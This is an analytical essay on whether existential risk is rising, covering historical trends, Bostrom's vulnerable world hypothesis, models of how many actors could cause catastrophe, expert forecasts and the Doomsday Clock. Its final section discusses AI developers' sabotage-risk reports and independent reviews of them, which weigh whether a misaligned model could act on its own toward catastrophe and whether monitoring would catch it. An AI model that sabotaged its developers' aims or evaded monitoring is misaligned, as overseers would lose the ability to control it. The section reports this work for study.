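*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that existential risk has grown along with human power over the past ten thousand years, so we should expect another rapid gain in power to raise the risk further. The post leaves AI out of this historical comparison to avoid assuming its conclusion, but a reader replied that the argument is still circular. The reader argued that technological progress did not put humanity's existence at risk until about 1945. Michael Faraday's experiments in the nineteenth century would count as dangerous only if they helped lead to something dangerous later, such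 as AI, but whether AI is dangerous is the point in dispute.

The author replied that there has never been an existential catastrophe of any kind, so anyone who concludes that bioweapons pose an existential risk must be relying on something other than precedent. The author thinks we should judge the risk at a given time by how close humanity was to disaster.

We can recognise a danger before it has killed everyone, but we don't need a ten-thousand-year trend to do so. We worry about bioweapons because we know how pathogens spread and kill. The evidence for the trend is also weak. If technology posed almost no existential risk before 1945 and some risk afterwards, history contains one clear rise. That rise shows that a new technology can raise the hazard rate, but it can't establish a doubling time or how dangerous the next technology will be.

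A similar disagreement appears in *contra hanson on ai risk*, a post written against the economist Robin Hanson. It argues that people have been lucky that no advance in AI has yet fed on itself rapidly, and that a later one might do so too fast for anyone to control. The reply was that the critic called it arbitrary to estimate rates from historical trends but offered "no other basis". It's reasonable to ask for another basis, but keeping the old rate also requires an argument that the next advance will resemble the previous ones in the ways that matter for safety.

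### What would support a rise?

A claim that risk will rise can be supported by a known mechanism whose causes researchers can measure. In Sotos's model, the hazard rate depends on how many people could end civilisation and how likely each is to do it. For nuclear weapons, he counts about two such people, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a future biological weapon, he uses the roughly 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If that many people could end civilisation, the hazard rate would be far higher unless each was much less likely to act. But his estimate concerns a technique that nobody has yet described. To show that the hazard is rising now, researchers would need evidence that such a weapon is becoming feasible, that more people can make and deliver it, and that defences are not keeping up.

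Leading indicators, such as the tyre failures before the Concorde crash, are another kind of support. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes how NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it nearer 1 in 100. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely. There was a 79% chance of that even if the engineers were right, so the flight record could not show that the managers' figure was correct.

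Damage to the seals in the booster rockets was a much better warning. Hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a seal fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge that stays up under its expected load but has a beam crack a third of the way through, which would mean that the design had failed.

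He also found that successful flights had led NASA to relax its standards. Officials became more willing to fly with a flaw after a shuttle had flown safely with it. These successes were therefore changing the process whose safety officials wanted to judge. Similarly, governments that see no catastrophe may spend less on protection and so raise the hazard rate.

Forecasts would be a third kind of support if the forecasters had a good track record. They cannot build one on extinction itself, because someone who predicts survival every year will be right every year until humanity dies out, and then nobody will be left to check. Growiec and Prettner relay a warning that forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus are probably too optimistic, since points are worthless if everybody dies. Forecasters can still build a track record on nearer questions, such as when a laboratory will achieve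 a certain capability or how many people an epidemic will kill. Success on those questions would make their judgement more credible, though it might not carry over to an event that has never happened.

### Do false alarms show that we are safe?

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) collects a century of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attacks. In the 1950s many people feared that "cobalt bombs" would make the planet radioactive. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in *The Population Bomb* (1968), and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of exhausted resources and ruinous pollution. The article argues that these fears share a social pattern, but accepts that we should also judge each prediction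 on its own reasoning.

The more confident a prediction was, the more its failure counts against the judgement of the person who made it. Suppose experts had issued ten independent warnings, each with a 5% chance of coming true. Even if every warning was justified, there would be a 60% chance that none of the disasters happened. If each warning had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of ten failures in a row would be only about 1 in 1,000. The list of failed predictions is therefore strong evidence against the judgement of people who, like Baldwin, spoke as if destruction were certain, but weak evidence against someone who claims a risk of a few per cent.

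A list of false alarms also leaves out the dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Some alarms may have helped to prevent the predicted disasters. Palladium itself describes how wealthy countries required cleaner industry in the 1970s and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Other predictions were partly right. Writers between the world wars wrongly expected civilisation to end, but they also foresaw far more destructive weapons, and thirteen years after Baldwin's speech the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

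A history of failed predictions is a good reason to start with a low prior for the next one, but evidence about the particular danger then matters more. Palladium argues against nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years. It reports that smoke from oil fires in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models implied. If smoke from burning cities would behave the same way, the danger is smaller than the theory suggests. Palladium adds that Ehrlich helped to promote the theory. His mistake about famine is a reason to check the models carefully, but it isn't evidence of how long smoke stays in the air.

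## Does new technology raise the risk, and by what routes?

New technology could raise the hazard rate by making weapons more destructive, giving more people the means to use them, creating new kinds of danger, or changing the world faster than institutions can respond. It can also remove old dangers and protect people from new ones.

Growth in destructive power is the easiest route to document. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954 in which a single bomb exploded with about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had some 70,000 warheads between them.

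The risk from a weapon depends on both how likely someone is to use it and how likely its use is to be fatal to humanity. More powerful weapons make a war more likely to be fatal, but fear of retaliation may make war less likely, so they do not necessarily raise the overall risk. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom is mainly interested in what people might invent next. Besides the black balls, his urn of inventions holds white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed blessings. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, since he doesn't think humanity has been especially careful.

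He illustrates the point with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose Szilard had then realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Other physicists would soon have made the same discovery, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and batteries. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew that in 1933.

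The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition, which is also the present one, by three features:

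- States cannot watch their people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

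Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far below existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk stayed low. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

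He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do so | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation |
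| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours |
| 0 | Responsible people use a technology that has a hidden and disastrous flaw | A physics experiment that sets off a reaction which destroys the planet |

The history of nuclear testing includes a case similar to the hidden-flaw type. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. For the later Castle Bravo test, scientists calculated a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake was in the second calculation.

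When a technology makes mass destruction easy, changing people's motives reduces the risk only slightly. Bostrom calls such cases Type 1 vulnerabilities, and calls the people who would willingly cause the destruction the "apocalyptic residual". He estimates that halving this group would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a new technology would require. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the residual then lowers the chance that enough people are willing by about 10 percentage points. If the range extends to a million, with each tenfold step still equally likely, the reduction is about 5 points.

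For general protection, Bostrom therefore looks to much stronger policing and global governance. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He presents this as a reason for more surveillance, to be weighed against objections he mostly leaves aside.

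### Inventions are not independent draws

If an urn had a fixed share of black balls and each draw were random and independent, anyone who kept drawing would eventually get a black one. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, objects that earlier inventions can change how dangerous later ones are. A society that already has cheap, effective vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems may withstand an engineered disease that would otherwise have been a black ball. Extra wealth can also make safety affordable.

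Bostrom accepts part of this. He says a vulnerability can close when somebody develops affordable protection, and that a more realistic urn would have elastic bands tying some balls together. They disagree about whether protection will exist for every black ball and arrive in time.

The essay argues that drawing several balls at once is safer than drawing one at a time, because a danger and its antidote may then appear together. This is true, but the gain can be small. If an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and its antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the black ball has a 50% chance of coming out before its antidote. That chance falls to 49.5% with two balls per draw and 45% with ten. The essay also assumes that a civilisation that had discovered every possible technology would be safe. If that is wrong, some black balls may have no antidote.

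In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the urn is too crude a model because engineers develop technologies step by step from neighbouring ones. He wants researchers to map the "tech tree" and identify black-ball technologies before anyone develops them. Such mapping might work for a weapon that combines well-understood parts, but it would be harder for discoveries in basic science, since hardly anyone working on early quantum mechanics could have foreseen nuclear weapons.

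Some foresight is also necessary for what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. His example is discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. *Enlightenment Values* replies that a ban would mostly stop companies working on nuclear power, while North Korea would ignore it.

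The critics also argue that Bostrom's solution could be dangerous. *Enlightenment Values* observes that states caused the human disasters closest to his 15% threshold. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10% of the world's population. A world government with total surveillance could kill on that scale or enforce permanent stagnation. Ćirković adds that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and that oppression may enlarge it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade. Because this example is fictional, we would need studies of real extremists to know how large the effect is.

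### Counting the people who could do it

A simple model shows why it matters how many people have access to a dangerous technology. Suppose each of n actors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

| Number of actors | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Time with even odds of survival |
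|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 693 years |
| 100 | 1% | 69 years |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8 months |

No individual is more dangerous in the last row than in the first. Sotos approximates the last column by dividing 0.7 by the product of the number of actors and the yearly chance for each. With two actors, such as the American and Russian leaders, civilisation has even odds of lasting a thousand years only if each has less than a 0.035% chance a year of ending it.

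An estimate of the risk from a new technology is only as reliable as its count of the people who could cause a catastrophe with it. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses Sotos's count of 180,000 genetics authors and assumes that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation. The median lifespan of civilisation is then 3.8 years, but it rises to 251 years if there are only 2,755 actors with the same individual chance.

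Assuming that actors behave independently can make the estimated risk too low or too high. One attack may inspire others, as Bostrom expects. But if people tend to act in the same years, the average risk can be much lower than the model's estimate. Suppose each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 in one year out of ten, perhaps during a world crisis, and zero in the other nine. Each actor's average yearly chance is still 1 in 10,000. With 10 actors, the average yearly risk remains about 0.1%, but with 10,000 actors it is 10% instead of 63%, because several would strike in the same crisis and only the first catastrophe counts.

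Uncertainty about the individual chance has a similar effect. If there is a 90% probability that none of the 10,000 would ever act and a 10% probability that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting each year, the risk in the first year is again 10%. Sotos argues that variation in the individual chance around an average can only shorten expected survival. That holds when actors differ around a known average, but not when they all share the same unknown chance.

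Real actors also differ in competence. Sotos counts only those with the "full stack", meaning the ability both to obtain a weapon and to deliver it. If that applied to 1 in 100 of the 10,000 actors, the yearly risk would be 1%. He concedes that far fewer than 180,000 people are engineering artificial organisms today. Bostrom mentions that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither caused a global catastrophe, so their efforts are better evidence of motive than of ability. Long training may put off most people with such motives, but somebody might train for that purpose, and one capable person who is certain to act adds more risk than thousands who almost certainly won't.

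Defences can improve too. If they stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the risk from 10,000 actors falls to 1%, so a hundredfold improvement in defence roughly offsets a hundredfold increase in the number of actors. Sotos doubts that defence will keep up in biology. People would have to detect an attack, develop a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease spread, and they might have to start again for a new disease. Better air filtration, which Bostrom recommends, avoids some of these steps because it doesn't depend on identifying the germ first.

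Even if all the assumptions held, the model would not necessarily measure existential risk. In Sotos's version, civilisation ends when it can no longer communicate with other stars, but survivors of such a collapse might rebuild.

### The claim of double-exponential growth

Shovelain and Turchin criticise Sotos for holding the number of actors constant. In their model, the probability of catastrophe shows "at least double exponential growth", so most of the danger falls within a "dangerous decade" that could begin in the 2020s.

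A double exponential is an exponential function whose exponent is also exponential. If the number of dangerous groups grows exponentially and each stays equally dangerous, cumulative risk grows exponentially too, so the chance of survival falls double-exponentially. It also falls this way in the earlier example, where the hazard rate doubles every twenty years. A double-exponential fall is therefore no reason to expect the danger to peak within one decade, because the timing depends on the doubling time.

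Shovelain and Turchin also propose a more extreme version, in which each group's technology becomes more dangerous over time. They reason that a growing number of researchers will remove the remaining obstacles at an exponential rate. In the formula they plot, each group's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe after t years is 0.0001 × exp(0.5eᵗ). The total risk in their table climbs from 2% to 100% in about ten months. But the formula gives each group a 100% chance after 2.9 years and more than 100% after that, which is impossible, so the sudden jump comes from the choice of formula. The draft still contains a note about whether to cap it.

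The draft also cites as support the growing list of about ten main types of hypothetical existential risk. A longer list may mean that there are more dangers, or only that people have thought harder about them. The draft also compares home biology with computer hacking, in which new viruses multiplied a thousandfold in the 1980s and malware reached a million pieces a day in the 2010s. This harmful ability did spread very fast, but computers remained useful, partly because people built defences.

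Other models assume a much weaker link between growth and danger. In Growiec and Prettner's model, for example, the hazard rate rises only linearly. Survival so far is weak evidence about the strength of the link, since it had a 63% chance even in Shovelain and Turchin's milder table, whose dates are only illustrative.

### Estimates of how long civilisations last

Astronomers have reason to model how long technical civilisations last, since short lifetimes could explain why nobody has found signs of alien life. Sotos calculates that if a civilisation has a million actors, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending it, its median lifetime is about 700 years. Only one such civilisation in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years, but this figure assumes that the danger stays constant for all that time in every civilisation.

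Sotos also describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013) in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills half the population on average. Humanity lasts 8,000 years on average before fewer than 4,000 people remain. This is surprisingly long, since the starting figures imply about a thousand releases in the first year. Presumably the early attacks leave far fewer people to carry out later ones. That can't happen in Sotos's model, because the first attack ends civilisation.

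Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, use the lack of detected alien civilisations to estimate an upper limit on how long civilisations typically last. They assume that the galaxy has about a million Earth-like planets, each of which can support life for five billion years and produces one technological civilisation. If civilisations last 5,000 years, one exists at a time on average, so Rahvar and Rouhani set the limit at 5,000 years. If only one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the limit is five million years. They also accept that civilisations lasting up to about 100,000 years could coexist without detecting each other. The lack of detections is therefore weak evidence about humanity's own hazard rate.

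Physical limits could also end a civilisation. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) finds that if energy use keeps growing by about 1% a year, waste heat would limit a technological civilisation's lifetime to hundreds of years. At that rate, energy use grows about 20,000-fold in a thousand years. A civilisation could avoid this by ending this growth, moving energy production into space or reducing the sunlight that reaches its planet, and it would have centuries of warning. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisation as alternating between activity and collapse, depending on resources, governance and exposure to existential risk. A collapse followed by recovery ends a technological period, but it isn't an existential catastrophe.

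### When institutions fall behind

*Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), says that existential risk is increasingly likely and that technology is driving it. It focuses on biotechnology and AI, and warns that the pace of change makes it harder for those who govern risk to keep up.

Faster technological change can raise the hazard rate even if no new technology is more dangerous than the last. Suppose each dangerous technology takes 20 years to bring under control and adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual hazard rate until then. If one appears every 40 years, the annual rate averages 0.025%. If one appears every five years, four are not yet under control at any time, and the annual rate is 0.2%.

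*Enlightenment Values* argues that acceleration should reduce the danger because it also brings safeguards sooner. In the example, if faster progress also cuts the time needed for control from 20 years to two and a half, the hazard rate stays at 0.025%, and each technology adds only an eighth as much existential risk. The argument is strongest where the safeguard is itself an invention. Treaties, inspections and public trust may take just as long to build even if research speeds up.

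According to Bostrom, strategists widely believe that the nuclear standoff became more stable by the mid-1960s, once each side had weapons that could survive a first strike. That was about twenty years after Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis happened in between. But countries can sometimes act together in time, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol.

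### How technology lowers the risk

The clearest protection is against natural dangers. In the charity evaluator GiveWell's notes, *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), the researcher Carl Shulman describes government spending on asteroids as a success. Officials could expand methods known to work, and even a bad policy would not make an asteroid more likely to hit, whereas some nuclear weapons policies could backfire.

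But asteroids were never a large part of the risk. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, Shulman estimates that an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a million centuries. Removing that danger would lower the hazard rate by at most 1 in 100 million a year. Even if technology removed every natural danger, the hazard rate would probably fall by less than 1 in 87,000 a year, the bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's survival. A new technology that added 0.1% a year, like the ten actors in the model above, would raise the hazard rate by more than 80 times that amount.

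Protection against human-made dangers therefore matters more. Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks work against both natural and engineered diseases, though nobody knows how well they would work against a pathogen designed to defeat them. Research on these protections can also help attackers. *Enlightenment Values* points out that cheaper ways to make vaccines may make pathogens cheaper to produce.

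Shulman gives GiveWell four reasons why extinction risk could fall:

- Many dangers come with technological transitions, and there will be fewer surprises as humanity approaches the limits of possible technology.
- Violence has declined and large-scale cooperation has grown over history, as the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued, and this may continue.
- If people settle in space, a single disaster is less likely to reach them all.
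- New technology may prevent disasters, for example through surveillance or lie detection that stops lone attackers and reduces mistrust between rivals.

Shulman expects a civilisation descended from ours to exist in a million years, but his reasons concern the long run. He expects the risk to rise while humanity passes through the most dangerous transitions, so he and Bostrom can agree about the coming decades. Both think surveillance could help, and the objection that it might lead to permanent tyranny therefore applies to Shulman's fourth reason too.

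His argument about transitions assumes that dangerous discoveries will run out and that those already made will not remain dangerous. Even if ordinary violence has fallen over history, the chance of a very large war could have stayed the same. If three self-sufficient space settlements each had an independent 10% chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all three in the same century would be 0.1%. If there were also a 1% chance of a disaster that reached all of them, such as a war between settlements, the total would be about 1.1%, and adding more settlements could not bring it below 1%. Sotos expects civilisations to develop advanced biotechnology before they spread to other planets, in which case this protection would arrive after the danger.

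### Which routes have evidence behind them?

Of these routes, greater destructive power has the strongest evidence. Nuclear weapons gave a few leaders a capacity for destruction that nobody had before, and near misses show that those leaders could have used it. Nuclear weapons were also a new kind of danger, but we cannot infer from one case how often other new kinds will follow.

Some evidence suggests that more people are gaining access to dangerous technology. DNA sequencing has become far cheaper, and many more people have relevant skills. But nobody has shown that thousands of people can cause an existential catastrophe now, and more than seventy years after nuclear weapons were invented, only nine states had them. The evidence on whether institutions fall behind technology is limited to a few histories, which support different conclusions. A true black ball and a double-exponential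 rise in danger remain only possibilities, as does a permanent fall in risk through space settlement or perfect defences.

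## What do current estimates say about the level and direction of risk?

The best-known estimates are from *The Precipice*, in which Ord put the natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century, the total risk during the twentieth century at about 1 in 100, and the risk over the hundred years from 2020 at about 1 in 6. These correspond to average hazard rates of roughly 0.0001%, 0.01% and 0.18% a year. If he is right, the twentieth century was about a hundred times as dangerous as nature alone, and the hundred years from 2020 are about eighteen times as dangerous as the twentieth century.

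The rise since the twentieth century comes almost entirely from newer technologies. Ord gave nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and AI with goals that conflict with ours 1 in 10. His figures for all risks other than AI combine to about 9%. The total would be about 12% if his figure for AI is three times too high, and about 36% if it is three times too low. We cannot determine which is closer from the record of past disasters. Ord warned that his numbers were not objective or precise, and that he meant them only to show the right order of magnitude.

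### How Ord revised his estimates

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord kept these numbers because he had rounded them heavily and none had changed much, but he said which way he thought each risk had moved. His distinction between causal and evidential changes helps sort his reasons.

| Danger | Changes in the danger itself | Changes in what people know | Ord's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
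| Climate change | Lower emissions than feared | Extreme warming is less likely | Down |
| Nuclear war | War in Ukraine, the end of arms control, less money for peace work | None that he named | Up |
| Pandemics | Little new spending on defence, easier access to expertise, better protective technology | Health agencies are weaker than he believed, but vaccines can come much faster | Mixed |
| AI | A race between large companies, more attention from governments, a shift to language models | Which kind of AI advanced fastest | Mixed |

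Nuclear war is the clearest case of a danger that grew. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be extended again. Ord thought that stockpiles, which had been shrinking since 1986, would probably start to grow. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had withdrawn from the field. Larger arsenals matter because Ord's low estimate of the risk had rested partly on the fact that nobody knew how a war fought with the existing weapons could kill everyone.

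With pandemics, much of the change was in what we know. Vaccines had usually taken more than a decade to develop, but several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year. The pandemic also lowered Ord's opinion of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, both of which he had thought highly of.

It is harder to tell whether the changes in AI have raised or lowered the risk. The leading systems of 2019 learned to win games, whereas language models learn from human writing and so learn a lot about human values. Ord also pointed out that their abilities might level off near human level, and that they were not inherently agents. As he expected, developers have since used them to build agents that carry out long tasks, so that last point is a weaker reason for optimism now than it was in 2024.

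Commenters challenged two of Ord's judgements. One pointed out that the UN climate panel now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, which is new evidence that warming is more dangerous than previously thought. Ord agreed and suggested that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate too.

The other dispute was about the level of nuclear risk. A commenter put the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about 6 in a trillion a year, and calculated that Ord's estimate implied 5 in a million, more than 800,000 times as much. A second commenter objected that such a low figure requires extreme confidence in one's model. This objection is strong, because anyone who gives Ord's figure even a 1% chance of being right must put the average risk at 5 in 100 million or more, which is over 8,000 times the first commenter's number. The first commenter replied that a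 model deserves less weight if its predictions are implausible, and that past wars make extinction very implausible. But his data on wars began in 1400, so nearly all of them were fought without nuclear weapons.

### Surveys and a tournament

The researcher Michael Aird collected dozens of estimates, including Ord's, in a public database last updated in May 2020. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The philosopher William MacAskill put existential risk this century at 1%. Aird warns that the estimators had often seen one another's figures and were rarely estimating exactly the same thing.

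Estimates differ most on individual dangers. In 2020 one researcher put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and another, replying to Ord, put it at 0.05%. The 2008 participants thought weapons made with molecular nanotechnology were as likely to end humanity as AI, at 5% each. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, said he had made up his figure of about 10% and would give different numbers if asked again.

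The most careful attempt to improve on such guesses was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Rose Hadshar, writing with its organisers, reports that 169 people made forecasts in four stages between June and October. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Eighty-nine were experts on relevant subjects and 80 were "superforecasters", whom the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes as people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

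In the full results, which Karger and colleagues published in 2023, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the medians for extinction caused by AI as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and reports that months of structured debate did little to narrow the gap. Ten participants put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at exactly zero.

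| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 0.23% a year |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 0.18% a year |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% | 0.08% a year |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% | 0.01% a year |

Each row of the table comes from different people, and Ord's also covers more than extinction, so the decline from top to bottom does not show that risk is falling.

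In a smaller follow-up in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. After weeks of discussion, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still 0.12%, while the worried group's was 20%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader range of severe harms, the medians were 30% and 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage.

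By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

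Someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will kill people, so the experts are not necessarily closer to the truth about extinction. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says that questions due to resolve by 2030 may show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk.

### Asking the same question again

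To find a trend, researchers need to ask similar people the same question at different times. The tournament's accuracy study scored forecasts made in 2022, so it cannot show what the participants would say now. In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts every month for three years. Its questions are mainly about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society, so it may produce a good series of estimates on the causes of risk before it produces one on the risk itself.

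In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. They asked how likely it was that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% each time. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad, depending on the wording of the question.

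The researchers' forecasts can imply a rise in near-term risk even if their answer to this question stayed flat, because the question assumes that such machines will exist. In 2022 the respondents gave even odds that the machines would arrive by 2060, and a year later they gave even odds for 2047. If the harm came with the machines, a 5% chance of disaster and even odds of arrival would make a cumulative probability of 2.5% by 2060 under the first forecast, and the same probability thirteen years earlier under the second.

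Prediction platforms can also keep a question open for years. Aird recorded that in July 2019, Metaculus forecasts for human extinction by 2100 had a median of 1% and a mean of 8%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. A trend drawn from such a platform depends on which average is used, and may also reflect changes in who takes part each year.

### The Doomsday Clock

The longest series of judgements about global danger is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first printed on its cover in 1947. Midnight stands for a catastrophe caused by humans. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the first clock at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, then decided when to move the hands until he died in 1973. Since then the magazine's Science and Security Board has set the clock, after consulting sponsors who include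 Nobel laureates. The board considers nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies, and judges whether humanity is safer or in more danger than a year ago and than in earlier decades. In January 2026 it set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest so far.

The Doomsday Clock's setting isn't a probability, because it refers to no defined event or period, and no formula links it to the chance of anything. In 1991, after the Cold War, the clock was set at 17 minutes to midnight. That is twelve times as far from midnight as the current setting of 85 seconds, but the board that sets the clock does not claim that catastrophe has become twelve times as likely.

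The clock also moves too slowly to follow a crisis. It stood at seven minutes to midnight before, during and after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and when it next moved, in 1963, it moved away from midnight, to twelve minutes. The board also widened the clock's scope by adding climate change in 2007. The clock is a fair record of how worried a group of well-informed people have been, and about what, but we can't use it to work out whether the hazard rate is 0.01% or 1% a year.

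### A low rating that may not last

AI companies now produce their own series of risk estimates. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had deployed by that summer. It considered whether a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached nearly the same conclusion about a newer model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), partly because people had already used the model for several weeks without a major incident.

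Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to mid-July, raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", though Anthropic accepted that the evidence might still support the old rating. These ratings are hard to compare with numerical estimates, since one step could mean a slight change in probability or a tenfold one. Between its February and August reports, the company also changed its thresholds for two other dangers, automated AI research and novel biological or chemical weapons. A series of ratings can mislead if the developer revises the thresholds as the models improve.

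In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the August rating as a best guess. An AI model might not cause a catastrophe for three broad reasons: it is unable to, it has no tendency to, or people would stop it. The reviewers relied mainly on the first, citing the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

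The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and their review was fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, this is the clearest current example of a low risk that gives little assurance about later risk. If good alignment had kept the risk low, a more capable model trained the same way might be just as safe, but a limit on capabilities protects people only until someone builds a model without that limit.

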